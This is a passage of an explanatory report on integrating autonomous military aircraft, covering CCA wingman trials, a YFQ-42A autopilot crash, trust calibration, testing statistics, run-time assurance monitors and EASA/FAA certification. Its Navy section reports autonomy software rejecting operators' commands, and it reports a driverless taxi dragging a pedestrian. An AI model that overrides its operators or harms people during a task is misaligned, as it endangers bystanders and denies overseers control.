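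### Formation flights and Emerald Flag

Flying several wingmen together adds a connection between the machines themselves. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two of Anduril's wingmen flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres with Hivemind over the Nevada test range on 26 October 2026. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the flight as the first in which these aircraft flew in a multi-ship formation and carried out tactics against air opponents beyond visual range.

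*Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) attributes news of the formation flight, made public on 10 November, to Shield AI, whose software was under test. The two aircraft were the same model and ran the same mission software. This is the easiest case for coordination because each program can use its own rules to predict what the other will do. Wingmen from different makers, with software from different vendors, would have to exchange their plans explicitly or keep further apart.

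A larger trial, Emerald Flag, was beginning in December. Eglin's test wing has led the exercise since 2020, and it focuses on networks and on command and control. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* on 3 December that flight trackers had followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s from Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force confirmed the departure but withheld other details of the journey for security reasons.

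Even the journey tested integration, because the four aircraft can't refuel in the air and had to cross about 1,785 miles of airspace where civil rules tightly restrict uncrewed flight. Trevithick and Altman think crewed aircraft must have escorted them, and that the planning may prove as valuable as the exercise.

At Emerald Flag, the wingmen were due to join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive mission for the first time. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the experimental unit, said in September that it would also be the first live demonstration of the whole chain. He expected it to answer basic questions, such as "does the radio work properly?" and whether the button a pilot presses to designate a target works.

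These questions are good ones for a first attempt, since a flight with one wingman and one fighter may not raise them. Four aircraft can form six pairs, and twelve can form 66. Not every pair needs to exchange data, but more pairs create more chances for radio traffic, conflicting instructions and wrong identifications. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* (2026) called the evaluations the largest so far for these aircraft. No results were public as of 3 December.

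### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that its maker, General Atomics, owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, said it was premature to speculate about the cause. The company and the Air Force then held a joint review.

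General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) identified "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" on 21 May. The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and flights resumed after a pause of about six weeks.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) points out that the fault lay outside the mission software that Shield AI and Collins supply, because the autopilot belongs to the flight autonomy. This separation gave engineers less software to search and repair, but it could not save the aircraft, because the mission software depends on the flight software to carry out its instructions.

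David Alexander, the General Atomics president, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The wingman needed a new autopilot for fighter-like turns, and the new one had made only about 43 flights. The old autopilot's long record was therefore weak evidence of how the new one would perform.

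Trimble describes the new autopilot as a non-linear inversion design. Such an autopilot contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and works it backwards, from the motion it wants to the control movement that should produce it. For pitch, a simplified version is

δ = (I·a − M)/C

where δ is the elevator movement, a the pitch acceleration that the autopilot wants, I the aircraft's resistance to rotation, M the turning force that the air already exerts, and C the turning force from each unit of elevator movement. M depends on the position of the centre of gravity. If the computer's value of M is wrong by ΔM, the pitch acceleration is wrong by ΔM/I.

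A small error in the autopilot's figure for the aircraft's centre of gravity can matter. For example, if a 4,000-kilogram aircraft releases a 160-kilogram missile from a point one metre ahead of its centre of gravity, the centre of gravity moves back by about 4 centimetres, which adds a torque of roughly 1,600 newton-metres. If the aircraft's moment of inertia in pitch is 10,000 kilogram-metres squared and the autopilot still uses the old position, the nose begins to pitch up at about 9 degrees per second squared. The autopilot also measures the aircraft's motion and corrects errors, but close to the ground it may not have time.

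No public account links the April crash to a weapon. A YFQ-42A later fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported on 1 December. The test suggests the corrected autopilot can handle the release of a missile, at least in the conditions of that flight.

The autopilot miscalculated, the aircraft crashed, and the company corrected the program. The public statements don't specify whether the autopilot had received the correct weight and balance figures, so it is unclear whether this was an integration failure. If the figures were correct, the fault was in one component. If they were for a different load, or in a form the autopilot wasn't designed to read, each component may have met its specification. The statements also don't explain which procedure should have caught the mistake before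 take-off, and they mention no problem with the radio link.

Almost all of this comes from the manufacturer. The Air Force took part in the review, but Helfrich gave no further technical cause in his statement. He said that "we pushed the envelope, identified a risk, learned from the data", and presented the crash as support for taking risks in testing to avoid them in operations. The argument is sound for an aircraft with nobody on board, but others can learn from a crash only if they know how it happened. The public summary contains much less detail than the OA-1K account, in which an official board named the cause and the contributing factors.

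The Air Force is accepting more risk in a related area, the approval of combinations of aircraft and weapons. Colonel Alec Spencer, whose office grants these approvals, told the forum that he wants to rely more on modelling and comparison with similar cases, and less on exhaustive flight tests. When the need is urgent, he would accept an 80% solution instead of a 99.9% one, provided that engineers describe the remaining risk. Modelling works best when the new combination resembles an old one, and earlier experience did not carry over to the wingman's autopilot.

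### The US Navy's uncrewed boats

The US Navy had a series of failures with small uncrewed boats off California in 2025. In the first, that May, more than a dozen boats stopped responding to commands during an exercise, according to The Wall Street Journal. Their software, Anduril's Lattice, rejected the operators' inputs, and the boats idled as a safety measure, then drifted and became hazards to other vessels. Sailors warned in a later report that such failures could kill people. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of testing.

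Reuters reported two more accidents in August. In one, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. In the other, in July, a boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. One of these two boats was made by Saronic and the other by BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

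That last point concerns an integration problem at the same kind of boundary that A-GRA is meant to standardise in aircraft. The evidence is weaker than an official finding because it comes from one unnamed person and the Navy declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, after the July collision, which is consistent with a software problem but doesn't establish who caused it.

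The May failure shows how a sensible fallback can become dangerous when many vehicles use it together. A boat that loses valid commands is usually safer idling than continuing, but a dozen idle boats in a shipping lane are an obstacle, even though each may have met its own safety requirement.

### A driverless car that pulled over

A fallback also caused harm on the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its fallback was then to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to do so.

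Engineers at Exponent, hired by Cruise's lawyers to investigate, found that the taxi had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. If that classification had been right, pulling over would have been reasonable, because it clears the road after a minor collision. A component fault therefore led the taxi to pull over automatically, which caused a second injury. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software and acknowledged in its recall notice that a car might pull over when it should stay where it was.

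Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for not fully reporting the crash.

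## Trust, reliability and certification

Pilots hand part of a flight to a machine because they expect it to work, and regulators approve the machine because they have evidence that it does. Reliability is how often the system works, trust is what the operator expects of it, and reliance is how the operator behaves, such as leaving the autopilot on or looking away from its display.

How much pilots rely on an autopilot can differ from how much they trust it. A pilot who is busy with other tasks may rely on an autopilot they distrust, and one who trusts it completely may still fly by hand for practice.

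### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when reliance matches reliability in each situation, not just on average. Suppose an autonomous co-pilot has to abandon one in 1,000 landing approaches in clear weather but one in five in icing. The human pilot, flying by hand, abandons one in 100 in clear weather and one in 20 in icing. Of every 1,000 approaches, 50 involve icing.

| Who flies | Abandoned in clear weather | Abandoned in icing | Total |
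|---|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Always the pilot | 9.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| The machine in clear weather, the pilot in icing | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The machine completes about 98.9% of its approaches overall. A pilot who expected that rate every time would be right about its overall performance but would rely on it far too much in icing. The human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See (2004) used "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

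How much a pilot should rely on the automation also depends on how well the pilot would do without it. If a pilot flying manually would abandon 30% of approaches in icing, leaving the automation on would be better, even though it fails 20% of the time.

Pilots learn this slowly from experience, because the machine fails in icing only about once in every 100 approaches of all kinds. A pilot who makes 50 approaches a year would wait two years, on average, to see the first failure. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a quicker method in 2006. They gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice, and each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those who saw the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. But the 131 students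 who chose between uncrewed vehicles got no overall benefit from a confidence display.

People also adjust their trust after a failure, but they may adjust it too broadly. Most participants in the Georgia Tech simulator told Agbeyibor and colleagues that in real life they would trust the automated pilot in open areas but hesitate to trust it close to enemy ships. The researchers call this calibration, but in the busy scenario the aircraft generally took less damage when the automated pilot handled avoidance, so steering by hand near every ship might have increased the damage. A better rule would have been to trust it near a single weapon ring and watch it closely where several overlapped, because its method could fail there, but nobody had told the participants this.

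### Measuring trust in flight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019, planning for AI to fly a dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. Pilots will leave the dogfight to the AI only if they trust it. DARPA (2023) described flights in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, where cockpit sensors recorded pilots' physiological responses for clues about how much they trusted the AI.

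In a live-flight experiment, nine evaluation pilots worked on a mission-management task in nine scenarios while an autonomous agent flew their own aircraft in a dogfight. Researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and task performance, and found potential indicators of trust. These indicators are hard to interpret because the same measurement can have different causes. A pilot who rarely looks at the agent's display may trust the agent or may be too busy with the other task, and a racing heart may result from fear or a 5 g turn.

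Researchers can tell whether a pilot's trust is well calibrated only by comparing it with the agent's actual performance in each kind of engagement. Suppose the agent breaks a safety limit in one of every 200 easy engagements and one of every ten hard ones. A pilot who checks it equally often in both is poorly calibrated, however calm or nervous they are. SoarTech, a DARPA contractor, modelled pilots' trust from their physiology and their interactions with the system. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes comparing that trust with the AI's capabilities as the next step. I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions plans for "trust-calibration flights" in the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that AI can fly it.

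The X-62A results that officials released in 2024 were mostly about performance. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the aircraft made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023. These included the first dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and a human-flown one, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Officials called the results impressive but withheld the AI's win-loss record on national security grounds, Breaking Defense (2024) reported.

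Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the AI but weaker evidence about trust, because a safety pilot's whole job is to watch the AI and be ready to take over, whereas the programme's eventual user would be busy with other tasks.

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested AI in a Gripen E fighter. Saab's press release, published in EDR Magazine as *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025), describes three flights in which the aircraft gave control to Helsing's agent, Centaur. Centaur flew manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D, according to Breaking Defense. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’*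 reports that the first two tests took place "via a simulator", which conflicts with Saab's account unless the phrase means that a real Gripen flew against simulated opponents.

GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that the trials also covered changing mission parameters and missing data. Pilots need tests like these to learn when an agent performs worse. Researchers could also measure reliance simply by comparing how often pilots accept good and bad cues to fire. If pilots accepted 95% of good cues and 90% of bad ones, they would be deferring to Centaur and hardly judging its advice. The companies have mainly publicised what Centaur did.

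*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator study that measured more about the people flying. Participants flew a Rafale fighter on strike missions without assistance, with a simple autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI that recommended taking over and let them accept or refuse. Average performance scores were 64%, 81% and 89% respectively, and reported workload fell slightly as assistance increased. The averages are consistent with only eight flights per condition (four people flying each condition twice). If participants flew the conditions in the order listed, the AI came last in each round, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The questionnaires covered workload, stress and situational awareness but not trust, and the paper suggests measuring the percentage of takeovers in future.

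The US Air Force builds trust in its wingmen through repetition, which officers on the panel that Cantwell describes called "sets and reps". They want everyone who shares the airspace to see repeatedly that wingmen stay in their assigned blocks of sky and behave predictably. They also hope to fix the software after each flight and have an improved version ready the next day. These aims conflict because good flights with one version are evidence about the next only if the changes did not affect the behaviour in question, and a pilot cannot see whether they did.

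### Debriefing a wingman

After a mission, pilots hold a debrief to work out why it went as it did. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing a tool called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine) so that they can include their uncrewed wingmen. ARCADE analyses the mission plan and flight data, and pilots can question it as they would question a human wingman. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, says that pilots could find the answers in the raw data themselves, but a debrief may raise dozens of questions. The laboratory has delivered a prototype to the Air Force's experimental wingman unit. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledges that ARCADE is subject to the same problems as public language models, including bias and hallucinations (plausible statements that the model makes up).

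An answer can cite only real facts and still give the wrong cause. Suppose a wingman turned left during a search when the data showed a missile ring ahead and a storm to the right, and ARCADE answers that the wingman turned to avoid the ring. The ring was there, but a learned controller contains no explicit rule about rings to check this answer against, and ARCADE may have given the reason a human pilot would have had.

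Engineers can check whether the ring caused the turn by running the same version of the software on the recorded inputs with the ring deleted. If the simulated wingman now flies straight, the ring made the difference. If it still turns, the answer may be wrong, or the storm alone may have been enough to cause the turn, so the engineers have to run it again without the storm, and then without either. With ten possible causes there are 1,024 combinations, so they would have to test only the most likely ones. They also need a complete record of the inputs, including any random numbers the software used. The altered scene has to be realistic too, because a learned controller may behave oddly in a scene unlike anything in its training.

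Human explanations are unreliable too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who, given four identical pairs of stockings, chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Engineers can test what caused an autonomous wingman's decision by rerunning its software with one input changed, which they can't do with a person. A debriefing tool that marked each answer as a recorded fact, a tested cause or a guess could therefore be more trustworthy than a human colleague. If the tool gave all three in the same confident tone, pilots would trust the wingman more even though it was no more reliable.

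### What testing can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 0.05 with its sign reversed.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
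|---|---|
| 9 crews | 28% per crew |
| 21 flights | 13% per flight |
| 300 trials | 1% per trial |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion per hour |

All nine lone pilots in the A350 experiment switched off the correct pumps, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. Even if all 21 of the X-62A's flights had gone perfectly, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13%. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of those flights, so they were not repeated trials of one system.

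Under certification guidance for large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 750 years to accumulate them. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and fixing the fault would create a new system with no record. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA therefore argued in 1993 that testing can't establish this level of reliability for software.

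The conditions of the trials matter as much as their number. If the co-pilot in the icing example completed 1,000 approaches without a failure, the upper bound on its overall failure rate would be 0.3%. Only 50 of those approaches involved icing, so the upper bound for icing would be 5.8%. Simulation can supply millions more approaches, but they test the co-pilot only against the simulator's model of icing.

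Regulators judge ordinary software largely by how developers built it, rather than asking for billions of hours of testing. They expect developers to trace the code back to written requirements, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains why this doesn't work for learned software. A neural network may consist of thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement for the aircraft.

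### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is a way to use such software without proving that it is safe. A simple, verified monitor replaces the learned controller's output when it would break a safety limit. For a wingman that must stay above 300 metres, it might work like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, many times a second.
2. The monitor calculates how much height the wingman would lose if a backup took over now.
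3. If that would leave it barely above 300 metres, the monitor switches control to the backup. This is the switching condition.
4. The backup levels the wings and pulls up. It can do nothing else, so engineers can analyse it completely.
5. The learned controller gets control back once the wingman is well above the switching height, so that control doesn't flick back and forth.

An aircraft loses v²/2a of height in a pull-up, where v is its rate of descent and a is its upward acceleration. At 50 metres per second and 20 metres per second squared, that is about 63 metres. A half-second delay adds 25 metres, and a margin for altimeter error adds perhaps another 20. To keep the aircraft above a minimum altitude of 300 metres, the monitor therefore has to switch to the pull-up at about 408 metres. At a descent rate of 100 metres per second, it has to switch at 620 metres.

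Auto GCAS uses the same logic with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. A barrier function is less intrusive because it adjusts commands instead of replacing them.

A monitor and backup can greatly reduce the testing required. If the learned controller steers toward the ground once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one of every 100,000 such cases, the wingman breaks the limit once in a billion hours. About 30,000 failure-free flight hours would support the first figure, and 300,000 successful simulated rescues would support the second. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the cause of the controller's error doesn't also disable the monitor or backup. A faulty altimeter that fed both the controller and its protection would violate this condition.

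In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the primary system. In this example, the reason is that the backup can only climb, so it can't find a ship. The FAA also asks whether the monitor's model is correct and how much confidence the backup's guarantee deserves, which are harder to answer. For instance, a monitor with the wrong weight for a wingman could calculate that the aircraft can perform a pull-up when it can't.

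Run-time assurance also enforces only the properties that someone has specified. "Stay above 300 metres" is easy to write as a formula, but "search sensibly" isn't. If a missile battery moves and nobody updates its weapon ring, the monitor will keep the wingman away from the battery's old position instead of its new one. Limits can also conflict, as overlapping weapon rings did in the Georgia Tech simulator.

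An intervention may also surprise the pilot. For example, a wingman that was descending as ordered suddenly climbs, perhaps towards the pilot's own aircraft, while the display still shows the old order. An alert 200 metres above the switching height would give four seconds' notice at a descent rate of 50 metres per second, but alerting the pilot earlier would cause more false alarms.

If the backup rescues a wingman ten times and nobody tells the pilot, the pilot sees ten successful flights and wrongly trusts the learned controller more, so the debrief should list every rescue.

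### European rules

The European regulator, EASA, classifies AI by how much authority it has. This table combines EASA's concept paper of March 2024 with the summary that EASA (2026) gave to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September:

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | AI has no link to decisions |
| 1 (assistance) | Improves what a person perceives (1A) or helps them choose (1B) | Human, who also acts |
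| 2 (human–AI teaming) | Selects and carries out actions, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) | Human, or AI under human direction; the human can always override it |
| 3A (advanced automation) | Decides and acts | AI, with a human as a remote safeguard |
| 3B (advanced automation) | Decides and acts | AI, unsupervised |

The concept paper covers AI that learns from data, so it excludes autopilots that follow rules written by engineers. EASA would at first keep learned components out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, which need the two highest levels of assurance. It would also bar safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

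EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2 (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, 2025). In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

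In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trained Centaur. The draft includes operations in which the human is remote or absent. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), under the draft an independent system could replace the human monitor, and an AI that clearly made flying safer overall could qualify for a slightly lower level of assurance, though never where its failure would be catastrophic.

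The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority". It warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this position would rule out much of Level 2. It would protect pilots from answering for a machine's choices, but if applied to every automated system, it would also stop ground collision avoidance from acting when the pilot is unconscious and can't make a decision.

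The timetable is uncertain. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reported that EASA anticipated human–AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expected to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035.

### The FAA's approach

EASA refers to human–AI teams, whereas the FAA rejects the comparison with a human. In its roadmap, the FAA writes that "AI cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions, and deliberately avoids mentioning trust in AI. The FAA argues that describing AI in human terms blurs responsibility, which belongs to the designer unless the law assigns it elsewhere. It also worries that pilots will expect AI to fail the way people do.

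Some evidence supports that worry. Two of the Georgia Tech participants read intentions into the automated pilot's movements and were disappointed when it proved less capable than they had imagined. ARCADE takes the opposite approach by letting pilots question a wingman as if it were a colleague. Avoiding the word "trust" doesn't remove the problem, because pilots will form expectations of a system whatever term the FAA uses.

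The FAA's roadmap separates learned AI, which stays fixed once in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess each version of a learned system before it flies, but a learning system could become less safe after approval. The agency gives learning AI lower priority and wants to gain experience with learned AI in less critical uses first. In 2024, it thought internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

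It also cites an early application in the newest standards for airborne collision avoidance, the successor to TCAS, which replaced hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models that engineers developed through machine learning.

### Certifying the machine or the pair

Neither regulator certifies the human and the machine as a single system with a measured failure rate. EASA comes closer. In its September paper, it acknowledges that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. But the approval still applies to the AI-based system rather than to the human and machine together.

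The FAA treats problems between people and automation as human-factors matters unless AI brings new risks. US rules for airliners already require cockpit equipment that trained crews can use to do their tasks safely, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands*, reported new draft guidance on human factors in August. But the FAA licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and approves airlines' training separately.

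If pilots miss more machine failures than designers assume, the pilot and machine together can be much less reliable than expected, even when the machine performs exactly as predicted. Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 hours, and its designers assume that pilots miss one failure in 100. They would expect the pair to fail once in a million hours. If pilots actually miss 30 in 100, the pair fails about once in 33,000 hours. Boeing made a similar assumption when it expected pilots to respond to MCAS within about four seconds.

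Regulators could ask manufacturers for evidence that crews rarely miss failures. Showing with 95% confidence that crews miss no more than 1% would take about 300 unexpected failures without a miss. A crew is unlikely to be as surprised the second time, so the trial would need about 300 crews, over 30 times as many as flew in the A350 experiment. Airlines already send their pilots to simulators for regular training and checks, and a trial this large could be run during those sessions.
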